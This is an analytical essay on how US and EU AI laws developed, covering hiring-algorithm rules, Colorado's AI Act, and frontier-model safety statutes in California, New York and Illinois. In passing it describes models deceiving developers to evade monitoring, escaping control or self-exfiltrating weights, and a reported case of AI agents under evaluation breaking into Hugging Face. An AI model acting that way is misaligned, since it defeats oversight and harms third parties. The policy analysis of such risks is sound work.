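The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of possible noncompliance among the same companies. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased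 risk for employers* (2026).

The 17 cases are only potential violations, because the same uncertainty about the definition applies to them. Still, the definition alone can't easily explain the gap between one and 17, because both teams looked at the same companies. The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, says the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

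Waiting for complaints did not solve this. A technology vendor's guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years. An applicant who doesn't know that software screened her won't know to complain. Timko and Schmidt write that the city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and they expect stricter enforcement. Their firm would benefit from that because it sells bias audits.

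### Colorado widens the subject

In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act. It covered "consequential decisions" about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care, government services and legal services. Developers, who make or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management program and assess each system's impact.

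There was a good argument for treating these subjects together. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) observes that software built for a single task raises similar concerns about fairness and transparency whether it screens workers, borrowers or tenants. An auditor can also test it against a defined task, and a second auditor can repeat the test.

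They argue that general-purpose AI lacks these advantages. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to compare résumés, the result depends partly on how she words the request, so a single impact ratio for the chatbot would mean little. The developer also may not know that anyone is using the chatbot for hiring.

### Two years of negotiation

Polis had doubts about the act from the start. He soon signed a letter with Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promising to revise it, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Technology companies and other businesses objected to the cost. School boards and school executives also said they could not afford to comply by the original date of February 2026, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado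 AI law*.

The legislature failed to agree on changes to the act in its regular 2025 session and again in a special session that August. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the August compromise failed mainly over how far developers and deployers should be liable when their software discriminates. Legislators instead postponed the act to June 2026, and Polis convened a working group of business, technology, labor and legal representatives.

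Elon Musk's xAI sued over the act on April 9, 2026, months before it challenged Minnesota's nudification ban. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to intervene on xAI's side. It argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

A court order suspended enforcement of the Colorado AI Act on April 27. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls it a temporary restraining order, but LawFuel describes it as a stay that a magistrate judge granted on a joint motion. If both sides requested the order, it is not evidence that the act was unconstitutional.

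Rodriguez introduced a replacement bill on May 1. It passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but it probably did not determine what they wrote. Rodriguez said the bill was "98%" based on the working group's proposal (The Gazette, 2026), and the effort to revise the act had begun almost two years before xAI sued.

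### What survived

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", a broader category than AI.

| Part of the model | Local Law 144 (2021) | Colorado AI Act (2024) | Colorado's replacement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Employers and employment agencies | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers |
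| Trigger | Tool substantially assists or replaces judgment in hiring or promotion | System is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| What to do | Get an independent audit; publish a summary; notify candidates | Take reasonable care; manage risks; assess impacts; explain adverse decisions | Notify people; explain the tool's role; offer correction and human review |
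| By when | Audit every year; notice ten business days before use | Impact assessment every year | Notice before use; explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Who enforces | City consumer protection department | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Penalty | $500 to $1,500 per violation | Up to $20,000 per violation | The same, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

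The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. Companies also no longer have to tell the attorney general about discrimination they discover. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes this as a move from internal governance to notice and consumer rights. Most of those rights were already in the 2024 act.

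The replacement is stricter in some respects. It removes exemptions for banks and credit unions, and its threshold for coverage is probably lower, which would make it harder for employers to avoid the law as they can in New York. A human reviewer must have the authority to overturn a decision and may not simply defer to the software, but a deployer has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

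The law also has courts divide fault between developer and deployer in suits under existing discrimination laws, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own misconduct to the other. Goodwin expects this to push companies toward the testing that the new law no longer requires. That is plausible for large developers, but a victim still has to suspect discrimination and sue, and nobody has to publish the figures by group that would help her prove it.

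A general chatbot falls outside the law if its developer does not intend or market it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. The exemption keeps developers from being held responsible for uses they never planned. It also lets them avoid the law, partly by writing a prohibition that some customers will ignore, although those customers would still have duties as deployers.

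Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. The guaranteed chance to fix violations expires in 2030, a limit Rodriguez had requested.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber also wants a narrower presumption about when software materially influences a decision, so the dispute over scope is now about the rules rather than the statute. Consumer groups, including the privacy organization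 EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same hearing in October.

### Where Colorado's provisions came from

The 2024 act's structure came largely from Europe. Goodwin describes it as modeled on the EU's risk-based framework, and the text supports this. Both laws regulate "high-risk" AI systems, call the organization that uses one a "deployer", and require risk management. Colorado's drafters probably took these categories from a very similar Connecticut bill rather than directly from the EU's law. Connecticut's Senate had passed that bill in April 2024. James Maroney, who wrote it, led a group of legislators from many states that worked on AI policy.

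The rules on rejected applicants are closer to credit law. The 2024 act required deployers to disclose the "principal reason or reasons" for an adverse decision, and federal credit regulations use nearly the same words. It also let people correct wrong data, as the FCRA does. The act provided for human review as well, which credit law does not require, though the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions.

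The 2026 law keeps this sequence of notice and correction, which Goodwin likens to the FCRA. The notice must describe the decision and the software's role in it, but it no longer has to give the principal reasons, a change that moves the law further from credit law. A rejected tenant could learn that a score counted against her but not what lowered it.

Lenders can use the notices they already send under the two federal credit laws if those notices also contain what Colorado requires. Schools can similarly rely on their procedures under the 1974 student records law, which also gave COPPA its precedent for parental consent. These provisions reduce duplicate paperwork and give regulated organizations a reason to prefer new rules that fit the forms they already use.

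There is little sign that Colorado copied the hiring laws. Neither version of its AI Act requires an independent bias audit or published impact ratios, the most distinctive parts of Local Law 144. The Illinois, New York and Colorado laws all require advance notice, but that idea is too common to show that Colorado took it from the other two. The hiring laws may have helped persuade legislators that the subject needed attention, but that would be a weak form of influence.

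### Similar bills in other states

Connecticut's bill died in the House in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, and a later version failed in 2025. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. An early draft of Texas's bill contained duties much like Colorado's, but the version that became law in 2025 dropped most of them for private companies and prohibits AI systems designed with the intent to discriminate.

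Polis shared many of the other governors' concerns but signed his state's bill and asked for changes afterwards. Colorado was therefore first in good part because of one governor's decision. The law did not spread to other states the way breach notification laws had. When the replacement passed in 2026, Rodriguez said Colorado was still the only state with such a law.

Other states used existing laws to regulate parts of the subject. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover discriminatory uses of AI in employment. California's privacy regulator wrote rules on automated decisions under the state's 2018 privacy act, and companies must comply from January 1, 2027, the day Colorado's law takes effect. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules cover a tool only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. A company can therefore avoid the rules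 by having a person with real authority review each output, but Colorado's law may still cover a tool that only assists the decision.

Connecticut eventually passed a different AI law. Since October 2026, it has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

### How much the repeal proves

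The Colorado case shows that a legislature can vote by large majorities to undo a broad AI law. But it is a weak test of lock-in because the 2024 act never took effect. Companies had not yet had to build full compliance systems. No rejected applicant had received a notice under the act, so the people it was meant to protect had no benefit to defend. Pierson's explanations of why policies last, such as sunk investment and organized beneficiaries, had hardly begun to apply.

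Local Law 144 has been in force since 2023, and so far the city has responded to criticism by promising better enforcement rather than a redesign. That isn't good evidence of lock-in either, because few employers have reason to campaign against a law that most of them can avoid.

Colorado's legislators also replaced the act, although simple repeal would have satisfied its harshest critics. KUNC reported that a coalition of labor and consumer groups called the replacement a good first step. Representative Javier Mabrey thought it did "nowhere near enough" and wanted consumers to be able to sue, but he voted for it because he preferred some regulation to none. Because the act already existed, legislators were choosing between two kinds of regulation, which is a modest form of path dependence.

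*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out the 2024 act, even after its repeal.

According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, a second 2026 law adds chatbot rules to the same part of the state code as the law that replaced the Colorado AI Act. These rules include age estimation, protections for minors and a protocol for conversations about suicide. One set of regulations will implement both laws. Chatbot operators will report each year to the attorney general, whose department must also police automated decisions about hiring, lending and housing.

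## State laws for frontier AI developers

Three states have passed laws for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California passed the first in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with laws that share much of its text. All three address frontier risk, meaning very large or irreversible harm, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model that escapes its developer's control. California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill in 2024. The New York and Illinois laws include parts of that bill that California's 2025 law left out.

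### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required yearly independent audits and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

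Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. His veto message argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Yet the law he signed exactly a year later kept the size test and dropped most of the bill's duties.

### The California Report

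After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53, the bill that followed, as an attempt to write those recommendations into law.

The working group drew partly on the history of the internet. Engineers designed the early network for a small community of researchers who mostly trusted one another, so they gave security little priority, and their successors have been adding it ever since. The group concluded that early design choices shape later policy as well as later technology, and that legislators should write rules they can adjust. The comparison only partly fits, because a legislature can usually amend a statute more easily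 than engineers can replace a network protocol.

SB 53's opening findings repeat several of the report's principles almost word for word, so the report's influence is unusually well documented. The report named third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency, but the matching finding in SB 53 omits third-party evaluations. An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final act requires none.

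Advocacy groups also carried ideas from one bill to the next. A California Legislature analysis lists SB 53's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

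Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they test models for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must comply with the framework it publishes. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

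The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

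- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

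Only SB 53's deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The law would not require a company to report the theft of its best model's weights unless somebody was hurt, although the same company would have to tell the attorney general if thieves took the Social Security numbers of 600 Californians.

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary each year.

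Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to report.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. The legislature took a similar view, acknowledging in its findings that smaller or less advanced models may one day need their own law. That supports treating SB 53 as a first step, although it collects reports on so few kinds of incident that it may not provide much evidence.

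### New York adopts California's text

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The New York drafters had worked from the vetoed SB 1047 and used its two-part test of 10^26 operations and $100 million. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and SB 1047 contained the same phrase. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. SB 1047 set the same deadline in nearly the same words.

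Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version has lower fines than the original proposal and omits the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. It also reports that language from California's law replaced much of the remaining text, including the definition of a covered model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amended act identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

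The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline and New York's preference for a stronger regulator. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers, and charges large developers fees to pay for it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) notes that the office can write rules, a power California gave its emergency office only in a limited form. Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

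### Illinois brings back the audit

When Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois used it as a model for SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) states that the law follows California's and New York's. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses SB 53's wording, including its unusual threshold of 50 people.

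Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws have the "same core regulatory template". Illinois added one major requirement, a yearly audit by an independent third party.

| Part of the model | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The same two tests | The same two tests |
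| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Incident definition | Four kinds, mostly requiring actual harm | Largely California's | Largely California's |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | None in the act | Yes, with stronger internal reporting |
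| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and an office in the financial regulator | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three acts lets injured people sue over a breach of its safety duties, though a California employee can sue over retaliation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each law applies to any developer whose models are available in the state, wherever the company is based. Another state's law therefore covers few additional companies, though it can add duties. Large developers are unlikely to withdraw their models from Illinois, so its audit requirement could serve much of the purpose of a national rule.

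### Where the parts came from

SB 53's whistleblower section is the one most clearly based on an earlier law, California's general whistleblower statute. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code has the same rule in almost the same words, and SB 53 repeats a mistake in it. Both texts refer to an activity "proscribed" (forbidden) by the statute where they plainly mean the whistleblowing that the statute protects.

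The incident deadlines are harder to trace. New York took its 72 hours from SB 1047, but where SB 1047 got them is uncertain. The most likely sources are laws on data breaches and cyberattacks, because the federal cyber incident law of 2022 also gives companies 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. New York's amendment is better evidence of a link to cybersecurity law. Hochul's signing memo, reprinted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), starts the 72 hours at a "determination" that an incident has occurred. The Department of Financial Services has used the same trigger and deadline in its cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers since 2017. The new AI office is in that department, so the rule is a plausible model, although the only evidence is the wording and the choice of agency.

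California's 15-day reporting deadline probably did not come from breach notification laws. The working group's report used the term "adverse event reporting", which comes from medicine, and drug companies have 15 days to tell the federal Food and Drug Administration about serious and unexpected side effects. The EU's AI Act also sets a 15-day deadline for many incidents. Either rule could be the source, but no statement from a drafter confirms either.

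The law enforces the published framework much as it enforces a privacy policy. A 2003 California statute requires commercial websites to post a privacy policy conspicuously and comply with it, and the FTC has long sued companies for breaking their own privacy promises. SB 53 likewise lets the company choose much of the content and penalizes it for false statements or broken commitments. Privacy law's influence on SB 53 is a guess, and it would extend only to the legal method, because the frameworks themselves came from the industry. The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily.

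The method has since spread beyond catastrophic risk, at least in proposed legislation. In Illinois, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would require both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan", comply with it and report incidents. If such a bill passed, laws on children and laws on frontier risk would start to share provisions directly.

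Audits have a precedent in finance, where American listed companies have had to publish independently audited accounts since the 1930s. Illinois's audit is more like a financial audit than a New York City bias audit, because the auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations rather than calculating a prescribed statistic. The Illinois drafters also had closer precedents in SB 1047 and early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, all of which contained independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* correctly notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as enacted, have no such requirement.

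### A temporary number

All three state laws set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy through President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". No model was publicly known to have reached that level. The threshold was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

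By then SB 1047 had adopted the 10^26 threshold, and SB 53 repeats the order's phrase almost exactly. The words "integer or" are evidence that the phrase came from the order. Developers train large models almost entirely with floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions, so a drafter starting afresh would have had little reason to mention integers. Drafters could also have chosen a different number, as the EU had when it set its threshold at 10^25, ten times lower. New York and Illinois then took 10^26 from the Californian texts.

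One reasonable argument for a training compute threshold was that developers can estimate their computing needs before training begins, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold of 10^26. The California Report considered training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but advised legislators to combine it with other measures and to make sure they could change both the number and the measure.

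The threshold of 10^26 operations becomes a poor guide to ability as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2023 would take one-eighth as many three years later, or 1.25 × 10^25. The state laws would not cover the newer model.

### Which Claude models the laws cover

Figures that Anthropic published on December 4, 2026, show that this problem is not just hypothetical. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The disclosure was part of an exchange with OpenAI about how companies might limit the pace of development.

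SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training, along with the original run. According to a discussion backslashN (2026) started on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's figure already includes those stages, so counting them does not bring these models back under the law.

Anthropic is almost certainly still covered. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, and the word "most" implies that some Claude models exceeded it. A commenter in the same discussion guessed that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, did. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million.

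However, most of SB 53's duties apply model by model. Anthropic must publish a framework for its frontier models, release a transparency report with each new one, and report incidents that involve them. Under the act, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving general-purpose models below the threshold. The act also does not require a company to extend its published framework to all its models. If a company did so voluntarily, the attorney general might be able to penalize it for not complying with the framework.

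SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover more models than its reporting requirements do. They define catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model" made by a frontier developer, and the act uses that term for general-purpose models of any size. An Anthropic employee could therefore report a catastrophic danger from a smaller Claude model and be protected, even though the company would not have to report the same danger to the state.

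Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models if used alone. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, McCandlish said that reliance on the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The claim is hard to check, because McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures. Even a lower threshold might not have brought the incident under regulation, since nobody died and the break-in would have had to fit the clause on deceiving the developer.

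When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's training compute threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. The recommendation deserves some credence because the lower threshold would likely cover more of Anthropic's own models, though it would also apply to its rivals.

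### Who can change the threshold

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department cannot change them itself. New York's office can make rules, but New York and Illinois both set their numerical thresholds in statute, and an agency normally cannot change a number set that way.

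Earlier texts were more flexible. The 2023 order let the Commerce Secretary replace the figure, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its definition from 2027. The states copied the figure but not the power to update it. This is a small example of a provisional choice becoming harder to change, though it is not lock-in, because each legislature could still amend one line.

California's department must prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. The current computing threshold is hard for them to verify because companies usually keep their computing figures secret, and Anthropic says that public estimates of its own were too high. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold by mid-2026, with a forecast of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If such forecasts rest on inflated estimates of each company's computing, they may overstate how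 many models the laws will cover.

By contrast, according to Crowell & Moring, the Trump administration's executive order on a voluntary program for frontier models sets no computing threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency define which models are covered. That makes the definition much easier to update, but a company cannot tell from the order alone whether it is covered.

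### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change that threshold without new legislation, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. The European law probably covers many of the Claude models that the American laws do not.

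Article 55 requires the providers of these models to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
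- serious harm to property or the environment

There is no minimum of 50 victims, so one death can be enough. The harm need not involve a weapon, a crime or a loss of control.

The act sets no number of days for general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, supplies them:

| Event in which the model is involved | First report after the company learns of it |
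|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Stolen weights trigger a European report even if nobody is hurt. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused to sign, so it has the same statutory duty without the code's fixed deadlines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

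The deadlines of two, ten and 15 days also appear in Article 73 of the AI Act, which applies them to high-risk AI systems, and in the EU's medical device regulation of 2017. Under the 2017 regulation, a manufacturer has two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten days for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the rules also share the term "serious incident" and a similar order of urgency. Europe's incident rules for AI therefore draw more on product safety than on breach notification, with the five-day deadline for cybersecurity as the main addition.

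### The fight over preemption

While the states were writing these laws, opponents tried to have Congress displace the laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so the effort returned to Congress.

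In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). This could have displaced New York's and Illinois's frontier laws before their duties took effect. On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. The bill came from their broader proposal, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

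The July bill looked much like the state laws. It combined risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, as supporters of a federal breach notification law had argued for earlier. That argument is weaker for frontier AI, because the three state laws are far more alike than the 50 breach laws and apply to only a few companies.

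In September, Senate negotiators considered a different bargain, a draft that would have imposed a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that states could exceed, citing that summer's incidents with groups of AI agents. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

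### Three bills that go beyond the states

By early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, and none would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, was still a discussion draft.

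All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. No state law grants that last power. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a company that breaks its own safety framework, but it does not let the attorney general block the release of a dangerous model.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
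|---|---|---|---|
| Government can block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every covered release needs approval | No | Yes | No, but models must meet federal standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Stronger state laws remain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state approach because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act departs most clearly from the state approach by requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues consider this requirement, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

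The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would have government staff test models before a company used them internally and before public release, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. The regulator could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to forbid fully automated AI research.

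Even so, the SAFE AI Act keeps the basic elements of the state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency among the act's requirements, and in it Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Those terms are too general to prove that the drafters copied SB 53, but they fit a pattern in which a stricter law keeps the transparency duties and adds to them.

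The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the delayed measures would begin in July 2028, six months after Illinois's first audits are due to start. The White House is moving faster on audits. Its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

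## Why some narrow laws spread and others did not

This history includes copyright takedowns, parental consent and breach notification because later laws borrowed from them, which creates a selection problem. Tracing a famous general law backward can often reveal a narrow law that supplied part of it, but it doesn't show how many other narrow laws supplied nothing. Judging whether a typical narrow law becomes a template also requires looking at laws that few or no later laws borrowed from.

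### Sixty-two internet laws

For *Net Regulation* (2000), law professor Yochai Benkler searched for every bill and joint resolution in Congress from 1989 through 1999 that used words such as "internet" or "electronic commerce".

| Congress | Introduced | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 101st (1989–90) | 15 | 3 |
| 102nd (1991–92) | 23 | 4 |
| 103rd (1993–94) | 34 | 3 |
| 104th (1995–96) | 66 | 5 |
| 105th (1997–98) | 275 | 29 |
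| 106th (1999 only) | 348 | 18 |
| Total | 761 | 62 |

About 8 percent of the proposals passed. Until 1995, most proposals were about using the internet in schools and libraries and for access to government documents. Then members of Congress began proposing rules on gambling, hate speech, junk email, tobacco advertising and gun sales. One bill would have stopped internet providers from offering accounts to "sexually violent predators".

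Benkler concedes that the method is crude. It counts a bill on publishing boxers' rankings the same as the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and it misses state laws, agency rules and bills that did not use the search terms. Many of the 62 had nothing to do with preventing harm, so the total is not a count of harm-specific laws. But it shows how unusual the DMCA and COPPA were. Both came from the 105th Congress, and few people now remember most of the other measures it adopted.

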